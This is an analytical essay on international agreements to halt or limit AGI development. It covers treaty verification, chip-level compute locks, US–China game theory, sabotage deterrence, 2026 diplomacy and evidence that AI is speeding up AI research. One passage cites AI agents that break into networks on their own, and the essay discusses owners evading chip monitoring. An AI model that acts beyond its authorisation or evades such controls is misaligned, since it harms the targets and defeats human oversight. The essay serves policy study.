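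Detecting a secret project through interviews and whistleblowers depends on people doing most of the research. A project that relied on AI researchers would need few human staff, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models couldn't speed up AI research much, so they focused on training and left the use of finished models largely unrestricted. That assumption is getting weaker. Frontier labs are trying to automate their own engineering and research, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run three copies of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and nobody would be monitoring what those copies worked on.

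Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising for secret projects, and automated reviews of computer code the most promising for known organisations. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum but not cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to betray them.

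### From suspicion to force

Suppose American satellites photograph cooling towers beside a small building in a country that has joined the treaty, and the register lists no data centre there. Article X allows governments to collect this kind of evidence and forbids members from hiding sites from satellites. Under Article XI, the United States could demand an explanation. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it.

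If the answer was unconvincing, the Council could order a challenge inspection under Article X. The government would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. The treaty allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in each country, so the Council would need good intelligence about where to look.

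The whole process could take about a week. In that time, 10,000 H100s could do $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, six times the legal limit. But a training run as large as the biggest in 2026 would take the same chips more than six years, so inspectors would have plenty of time to stop it.

If the Council found a violation, Article XI would let it impose closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If that failed, Article XII would allow members to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and governments would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, say when it would stop, and not use the attack to take territory or change the regime. Other members would promise not to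 retaliate if it followed these rules. Article XII would also apply to countries that never joined, even though they would not have made that promise.

The process works much less well against the United States or China. Each could veto an inspection on its own territory and any finding that it had broken the treaty. Its rival could then impose sanctions alone, or attack under Article XII without the Council's approval, which would be extremely dangerous between nuclear powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council members vote to stop it. With that rule, neither country could block an inspection by itself. But the rule is untested, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

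Article VII has a similar weakness. It lets sensitive sites, such as military data centres, limit foreign inspectors' physical access and rely more on automated checks. That may be the only way to get armies to accept the treaty, but a military site is where a government would be most likely to hide an AGI project.

### What can the nuclear inspectors teach?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Since 1997, countries have also been able to sign a protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. The agency can't punish anyone. Its 35-member board can report a country that it finds has broken its obligations to the UN Security Council, where any of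 the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is best where governments cooperate. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs, and the agency then confirmed it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Intelligence from other governments later helped the agency uncover undeclared activities in North Korea and Iran. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions didn't make it stop. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

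The IAEA's record is mixed. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping down the number of nuclear states. A few countries got the bomb anyway, and the world has survived. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI agency would have to do much better than the IAEA.

An AI enforcement agency would have a harder job than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors can detect enriched uranium by collecting particles with a cotton swab, but a chip that trained an illegal model looks like any other chip. The IAEA also mainly inspects countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would do its most important work in the two countries that lead the field. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for inspecting leading powers. Under START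 I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections on each other's territory in the first few years.

### Chips that report on themselves

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes an agency that would rely much more on the chips themselves and much less on inspectors. Each AI chip would contain a secret key for signing messages, much as a modern phone has a secure component that lets its maker lock it after a theft. The chip could then do several things that help enforce a limit:

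- **Prove where it is.** If a chip answers a signed message within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.
- **Refuse to connect** to chips that aren't on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Stop when its allowance runs out.** The owner would have to keep getting permission for more operations, and regulators could shut down a model by withholding it.

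In Aguirre's example, the United States would first ask companies to pause any training run above $10^{27}$ FLOP. Within about a year, it would require licences for clusters that can do more than $10^{18}$ operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s. The countries that make advanced chips would then set up an international agency similar to the IAEA, and chips would report their use directly to it. Member states would write the agency's limits into law. Besides capping training, these limits would bar any AI system from running at more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, so that it couldn't operate too fast for people to supervise.

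Under his rules for counting compute, a developer that trains a small model on a large model's answers must count the operations used to train both. Otherwise a lab could transfer much of the large model's ability to a small one that appeared to be well within the limit.

| | IAEA | Draft treaty | Aguirre's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Nuclear material and facilities | Training above $10^{22}$ FLOP, chips and research | Large-scale use of AI chips |
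| Main method | Inspectors, cameras and seals | Inspectors and national intelligence | Reports and locks built into chips |
| Who enforces its findings | Member states and the UN Security Council | The Executive Council and individual states | Member states, partly through the chips |
| Most serious gap | Secret sites and states that leave | Secret sites and the two vetoes | Older chips and owners who break the locks |

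Aguirre's training cap is 1,000 times higher than the draft treaty's. In March 2025, no lab had reached it, but the largest training run of 2026 has probably exceeded it. He intends the cap to prevent superintelligence and admits that it might not prevent AGI. He defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that matches the best humans in intelligence, generality and the ability to act alone. For AGI, he would rely mainly on licences and on making developers, including their executives, liable for harm.

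Aguirre's agency would be cheaper and less intrusive, since it would need to know how much computing a chip was doing but not see the data. He says that current chips have the hardware for a first version of the locks, but Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around today's security features and think reliable ones are two to five years away. Their caution seems right for a government that has the chips in its own laboratory, though Aguirre's locks might be enough for most companies. Because AI chips last only about four years, requiring locks on new chips would gradually cover most of the world's supply, but older chips without them would be a problem in the meantime.

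### What would it cost?

The largest loss from a ban would probably be the benefits of better AI. Companies could keep selling the models they have and make modest updates within the allowance of $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training. But nobody could train a new model as good as today's frontier models, perhaps for decades. Investors would also lose heavily, since the ban would remove much of the reason for spending commitments like Anthropic's $895 billion. The United States would give up its lead in AI.

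Whether a halt is worth it depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 60 million people would die during a ten-year halt whom AGI would have saved. A halt that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, without counting future generations. These numbers are invented but not absurd. Based on them, someone who puts the total risk at 0.1 percent should reject the treaty, while someone who puts it at 10 percent has good reason to support it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task.

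Inspections could leak secrets. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take data away and limits their access to what they need, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A company in Germany or Japan might have to reveal its methods to two governments whose own companies compete with it. The treaty could reduce this problem by giving the two governments only the findings unless there was evidence of a violation.

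### Could governments misuse it?

A government could use a research ban backed by prison sentences to silence scientists. Scher lists methods such as lie detectors, sting operations and software that records what employees do at work, and warns that governments could use them for political repression.

The drafters reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in history. That is a fair argument against doing nothing, but a treaty could stop a race without every method on the list. Checks on data centres affect a few companies, while tracking researchers affects thousands of people and could easily spread to their colleagues and students. An independent court that could overturn research bans and release people convicted under them would help, but the draft leaves all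 disputes to the Executive Council, including complaints about its own members.

The treaty forbids the United States and China to train new frontier models, so they couldn't legally use it to win the race for AGI. But their companies would keep the strongest existing models, and no one else could catch up. A country that objected would find it hard to leave, because Article XV requires a year's notice and the removal or destruction of the country's large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

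### How long could a halt last?

A halt becomes harder to enforce as the world builds more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that pause together. The weaker one is six months behind and has learned much of what it knows from the leader. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as it gets closer. But compute doubles every six months, so if it cheats two years into the pause, it could catch up in less than six months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, and both sides have to pay for closer monitoring.

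In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth starting. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts, but they show why cheap monitoring matters so much and why a treaty meant to last decades would probably have to limit the number of chips. Article VI allows the Council to cap yearly chip production, which would considerably delay the point at which monitoring becomes too expensive.

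Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and the world had controls against misuse and a jointly monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. They call many of their numbers guesses and say it is hard to predict whether the safeguards would work. They also say leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence first. The draft has no rule for making that choice.

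## Would the United States and China agree to be bound?

An agreement to limit AGI would achieve little without the United States and China, which together have about 90 percent of the world's AI compute by the bridge-power blueprint's estimate. Whether they would sign one and comply with it depends largely on what each thinks it could gain by cheating.

### Two models of the race

Suppose each government can either race to build superintelligence or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

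| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 12 instead of 10 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

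Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Their numbers match the table above, except that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 12.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

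(Their own table has the two players' numbers the other way round. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the best choice in every case, which is not the situation they describe.)

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race would be worth little even on its supporters' own assumptions, which are that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, a rival that is losing has good reason to attack before the winner finishes. An advantage that large also requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to learn to control it. And if the project succeeds, the few people running it would have the same advantage over their own country as their country has over everyone else. If the United States had a 70 percent chance of getting past each of these three dangers, it would have only a 34 percent chance of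 winning the race and remaining a democracy.

A state doesn't need to be certain of its rival to hold back. If $q$ is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth $10q$ on average and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$. Holding back is better when

$$10q > 1 + q, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

An 11 percent chance that the rival is honest would be enough to justify cooperating. That low threshold depends on numbers chosen for illustration. If racing alone were worth 8 and racing together 4, each side would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the other is honest.

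Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which trust fails. An American government thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that just as bad, so it builds its own. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one from 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even though they would miss some cheating.

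### Would the treaty enforce itself?

Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough" for a treaty once leaders understand how dangerous a race is.

But the numbers in the tables represent what leaders believe. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A president who expects to keep control of a superintelligence and doubts that China would attack will value racing alone at 12. One such government is enough to make the arrangement fail, because it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival's best response is to race too. A treaty would also have to hold after the leaders who signed it leave office.

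The prospect of conflict restrains a government only if it believes that others would really act. That threat is a form of enforcement, though a less predictable one than a treaty with inspectors and agreed penalties. Some of the strongest supporters of a ban expect it to need enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that some countries might recklessly go ahead anyway, and calls for monitoring and strict enforcement.

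Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive about inspections. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal military secrets. This is less of a problem when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on the weapon. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the very largest data centres.

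That is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because companies build enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers, and the same training run can produce a better office assistant and a better AI researcher. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence with much less compute or across scattered sites. Imperfect inspections may well be good enough for two governments that both fear superintelligence, but the inspections would need to cover what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

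### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country would try to dominate the others with AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

A rival would begin by spying on the project. If it saw a threat, it could turn to secret sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to military strikes on data centres. Building a data centre deep underground would give limited protection. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this could take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could interfere during construction.

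They believe the major powers are already in this situation, whether or not those powers realize it. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and they think a treaty without verification would be "toothless". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual sabotage may be the default, and adds that the threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to police themselves.

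The standoff is an alternative to a treaty, but keeping it stable would require many of the same measures. Governments would have to make clear what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They would also let rivals inspect projects, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches.

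It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. An AI project may become dangerous gradually and without any visible change, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. If each of two governments had a 3 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other's project warranted sabotage, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one such mistake within ten years. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that inspections would prevent many mistakes and that a government would start with milder measures. But the mildest sabotage is secret, and it won't deter a lab that blames the failed training run on a software bug.

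Sabotage also tends to delay projects rather than end them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The researchers accept this limit and don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect the risk of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept verification.

The most serious danger is war. Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to attack a project that threatened them, but they see this as a reason not to race, because a limited strike on a nuclear power might escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that cyberattacks would usually be enough and would do less diplomatic damage. That may be true of the first attack, but the country attacked could still retaliate with greater force.

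Deterrence would therefore work better as a backup to a treaty than as a replacement for one. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, force comes after inspections, sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations.

### What happened with nuclear weapons?

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

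The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

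The plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme while the United States still had the bomb and knew how to make more. Stalin preferred catching up to shared restraint on American terms, so he did not face a trust dilemma. An AI treaty would also have to settle who goes first. Washington would probably want inspections in place before it slowed its labs, while Beijing would want to see American labs slow down before it opened its data centres.

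Still, Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to propose a treaty like the Baruch Plan with China.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required much less than an agreement to govern AGI would, and it lasted thirty years. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear missiles but agreed to build hardly any defences against them, so that neither could attack without expecting retaliation. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. Each country used satellites to check that the other was complying, and both promised not to obstruct them.

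The Soviet Union cheated on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The United States complained for six years before the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the station. The treaty survived this, but the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences.

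This partly supports Katzke and Futerman, because two enemies kept an agreement for decades without perfect compliance or an international police force. But one radar station could not win a war, so Washington had time to argue about it for six years. If a secret AI project could produce a decisive advantage within months, the other side would have to react much faster and on weaker evidence.

### What governments agreed in 2026

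American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed to talk. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments published almost identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue more accurately than the White House's name for it, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was chosen only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

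*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The statements set no limits on AI and provide for no inspections. The White House was more specific about coal, saying China would buy at least 10 million metric tons over the next two years.

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese government network on their own, much as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, which could help both sides stop the agents if Beijing believed them. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

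Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

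The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, and neither can make binding rules. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments, researchers and campaigners to Geneva in July. At the same meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report calling for guardrails. The panel closely resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues imagined in 2023. It could give American and Chinese leaders a shared account of the danger, which matters a great deal if their choice between racing and restraint depends on what they believe.

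In September, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Three days after that, the White House announced its dialogue with China. Trump seems willing to make arrangements with Xi that he would not accept from an international body.

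Britain wants to turn such declarations into firmer commitments. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include them, but the group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.

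| 2026 | Subject | Form | What it commits the United States and China to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | UN dialogue and scientific panel | Meeting and report | Nothing |
| September | Dialogue and incident channel | Matching official statements | Talking, and setting up the channel |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remark | Nothing specific |
| November | Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remark | Nothing in writing |
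| November | Manchester Compact | British proposal | Nothing yet |

### The campaign for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal in 2023, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. His *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own army. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries. Members would respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence if a country tried to build it.

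He favors acting now because better chips and algorithms might soon make a superintelligence project too small for inspectors to find. By the time there is clearer proof of danger, a ban might be impossible to enforce.

The idea has supporters on both sides of American politics. Miotti lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who advised Trump, among those who called for a prohibition in 2025. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in both the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the British bill, but his government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Other campaigners prefer a delay. The AI Futures Project, for example, would put off superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, 2026, *New warning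 calls for slowing race to superintelligence*).

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to Miotti that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist" and compares his fears to science fiction. Governments did, however, agree in 1995 to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But they knew what such a laser would look like, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to rely on something like a compute limit, which would probably forbid some harmless models too. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away will consider that a serious drawback.

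Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is too hopeful. He observes that nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries, including the two strongest, keep their bombs, and a ban on superintelligence would not exempt the leading powers.

Aguirre calls for measures that don't depend on a treaty. Besides licences and liability for executives, he wants every country to halt the most dangerous research and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A group of countries with large markets could start on this without waiting for the United States or China.

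### Fear of cheating and of losing the lead

Someone can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still oppose a binding agreement, arguing that a democracy would keep its promise more reliably than a dictatorship. A secret American project would probably leak through journalists, courts or employees, while a secret Chinese project might not. This worry is reasonable, but it is weaker for projects on the scale of today's largest training runs, which would be much harder to hide.

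Some also think an American lead keeps the world safer. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate those who don't. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If superintelligence is coming anyway, supporters of this view would rather the United States controlled it, and a lead might give American labs a few months to work on safety.

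But, as with a merged Western project, politicians who wanted the lead in order to beat China might refuse to slow down to work on safety. The lead also shrinks if spies steal the model weights, and the more Washington describes the lead as a path to military dominance, the more reason Beijing has to steal or sabotage the weights.

China has its own reasons for doubt. A freeze would leave American companies with the best models and most of the chips, much as the Baruch Plan would have left the United States with the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Chinese officials also saw the United States abandon its nuclear deal with Iran after three years. China would be more likely to accept an agreement that let it catch up, but in Gan's model of a pause, the leader's position becomes less secure as catching up gets easier.

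In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement. The September dialogue is a small step towards one, and it was possible partly because neither side had to give up any of its lead. Agreements to report incidents or to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons wouldn't require that either. A limit on training would be the first real test of whether the two countries would agree to be bound, since the United States would have to give up some of its lead and China would have to let foreigners check that it wasn't using the time to catch up.

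## Which strategy suits which circumstances, and can they be combined?

The United States and China would have much more reason to accept a limit on training if AGI were two years away and nobody knew how to control it than if it were thirty years away and easy to align. A group of AI safety researchers has compared three strategies by how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment might be. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI so that careful developers stay ahead of reckless ones and use their lead to build defences, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small group of allies takes control of its labs and tries to reach AGI first. A global moratorium stops or slows frontier development until researchers know how to make it safe.

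### Timelines and alignment difficulty

The comparison concerns AI close to AGI, able to fully replace a remote worker on any economically or scientifically relevant task. It uses a scale of 1 to 10 for the difficulty of alignment. At levels 1 to 3, today's training methods are good enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers would need methods that are still experimental, such as tools for examining what happens inside a model. At levels 8 to 10, alignment would require fundamentally new ideas or be impossible. The table summarizes the results.

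| Alignment | AGI in under 5 years | AGI in 5 to 20 years | AGI in over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage; a moratorium if AGI is extremely close | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight; possibly strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

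Cooperation is a better strategy when there is more time, because defences spread slowly from one hospital, bank or water company to the next. With twenty years or more, laws can improve and researchers may find new approaches to alignment, even if the current ones fail. Starting a national race that early would only bring the danger sooner.

If AGI is less than five years away, the researchers think participants would be too tempted to break away for cooperative development to work. A single government project could keep dangerous AI away from criminals and hostile states if alignment is easy. If it is hard, it doesn't matter who builds AGI first, because nobody could control it.

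Strategic advantage works better if alignment is easy, but an obedient AGI would still give the project's leaders enormous power. The proposed safeguards are civilian oversight and constitutional limits, which those leaders might be able to ignore.

The grid records the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts with no preference among them. They think governments are most likely to adopt cooperative development and least likely to adopt a moratorium. These differences in likelihood can change the ranking. If a moratorium would cut the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points but had a 5 percent chance of being adopted, it would reduce the risk by 3 points on average. The average reduction would be 5 points for regulation that would cut the risk by only 10 points but had a 50 percent chance of being adopted.

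### How the three strategies fit the four

Cooperative development consists mostly of rules for private labs, with some shared access, because its supporters want defensive AI to spread widely. A moratorium needs an enforcement body.

None of the four strategies corresponds exactly to strategic advantage. Nationalising the American labs would be one version of it, and Forethought's joint project, which would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, would be another if China stayed out. A project that the two countries ran as equals would be cooperative, even though it had only one developer. MAGIC fits two categories, since it would be a joint project inside one facility and a moratorium everywhere else.

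The grid doesn't cover sharing profits or giving shares in labs to the public. Governments could combine either measure with any of the three strategies.

### Which choices can governments undo?

Nobody knows which cell of the grid the world is in, so it matters how easily governments can change course. Moving from regulation to a halt is relatively easy. A government that licenses large training runs already knows where the big data centres are, employs people who understand safety tests and has a legal limit that it can lower. It would still need other countries to halt too.

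Moving from a national race to cooperation is much harder. By the time American officials realised that alignment was hard, China would probably have expanded its own project and hidden part of it. China would also have good reason to suspect that an American offer to stop was a trick. The American officials would have to give up a project they had defended as vital to national security, and the evidence for doing so might be secret.

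As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is hard and that governments find out in two years. If they started with regulation and then had a 50 percent chance of agreeing to a halt, the chance of building AGI without being able to control it would be 15 percent. If they started with a race and had a 10 percent chance of agreeing to a halt, that chance would be 27 percent.

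A moratorium can give way to regulated development later, but chips may keep improving in the meantime. If compute kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, developers would have 16 times as much after two years and could make a sudden jump when the halt ended. Limiting chip production would reduce this problem. The researchers doubt that a moratorium could turn into a national race for a lasting lead.

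A failed moratorium could be worse than none. If it slowed only the labs that obeyed the law, the most careful developers would lose the lead that both of the other strategies depend on.

Being able to move from regulation to a halt also helps little if nobody does it in time. Congress could not agree on a stronger law after the incidents of summer 2026, and labs will have more money to lobby against one as they grow. Governments could partly solve this by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a halt, such as an AI that can fully automate AI research. A short timeline strengthens the case for a moratorium but leaves less time to negotiate it, so preparations have to begin before the danger is obvious.

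### Is progress speeding up?

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is probably speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

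The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

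The cause of the speedup also matters, because if Anthropic had simply bought more chips, progress would slow again once it ran out of money. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

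Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use public models instead and find that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from the unreleased models.

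Anthropic has a safety threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

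Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment.

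A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule. Both statements could be true, since a lab can release models more often without making more progress each year. But Kavukcuoglu's remark weakens the October report as evidence that AI isn't speeding up research there.

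### Which cells does the evidence favour?

If AGI is $T$ years away at the old pace and progress becomes $s$ times as fast, it is

$$\frac{T}{s}$$

years away at the new pace. The 2023 survey's date of 2047, when researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks, is 21 years from 2026. The table shows how that estimate and a shorter one would change.

| Estimate at the old pace | No speed-up | 1.4 times as fast | Twice as fast | 3 times as fast |
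|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 21 | 15 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 8 years | 8 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.7 |

On METR's central estimate, someone who expected AGI in eight years therefore moves from the middle column of the grid to the first, while someone who expected it in 21 years moves only from the last column to the middle. Google DeepMind's October report doesn't change either person's column.

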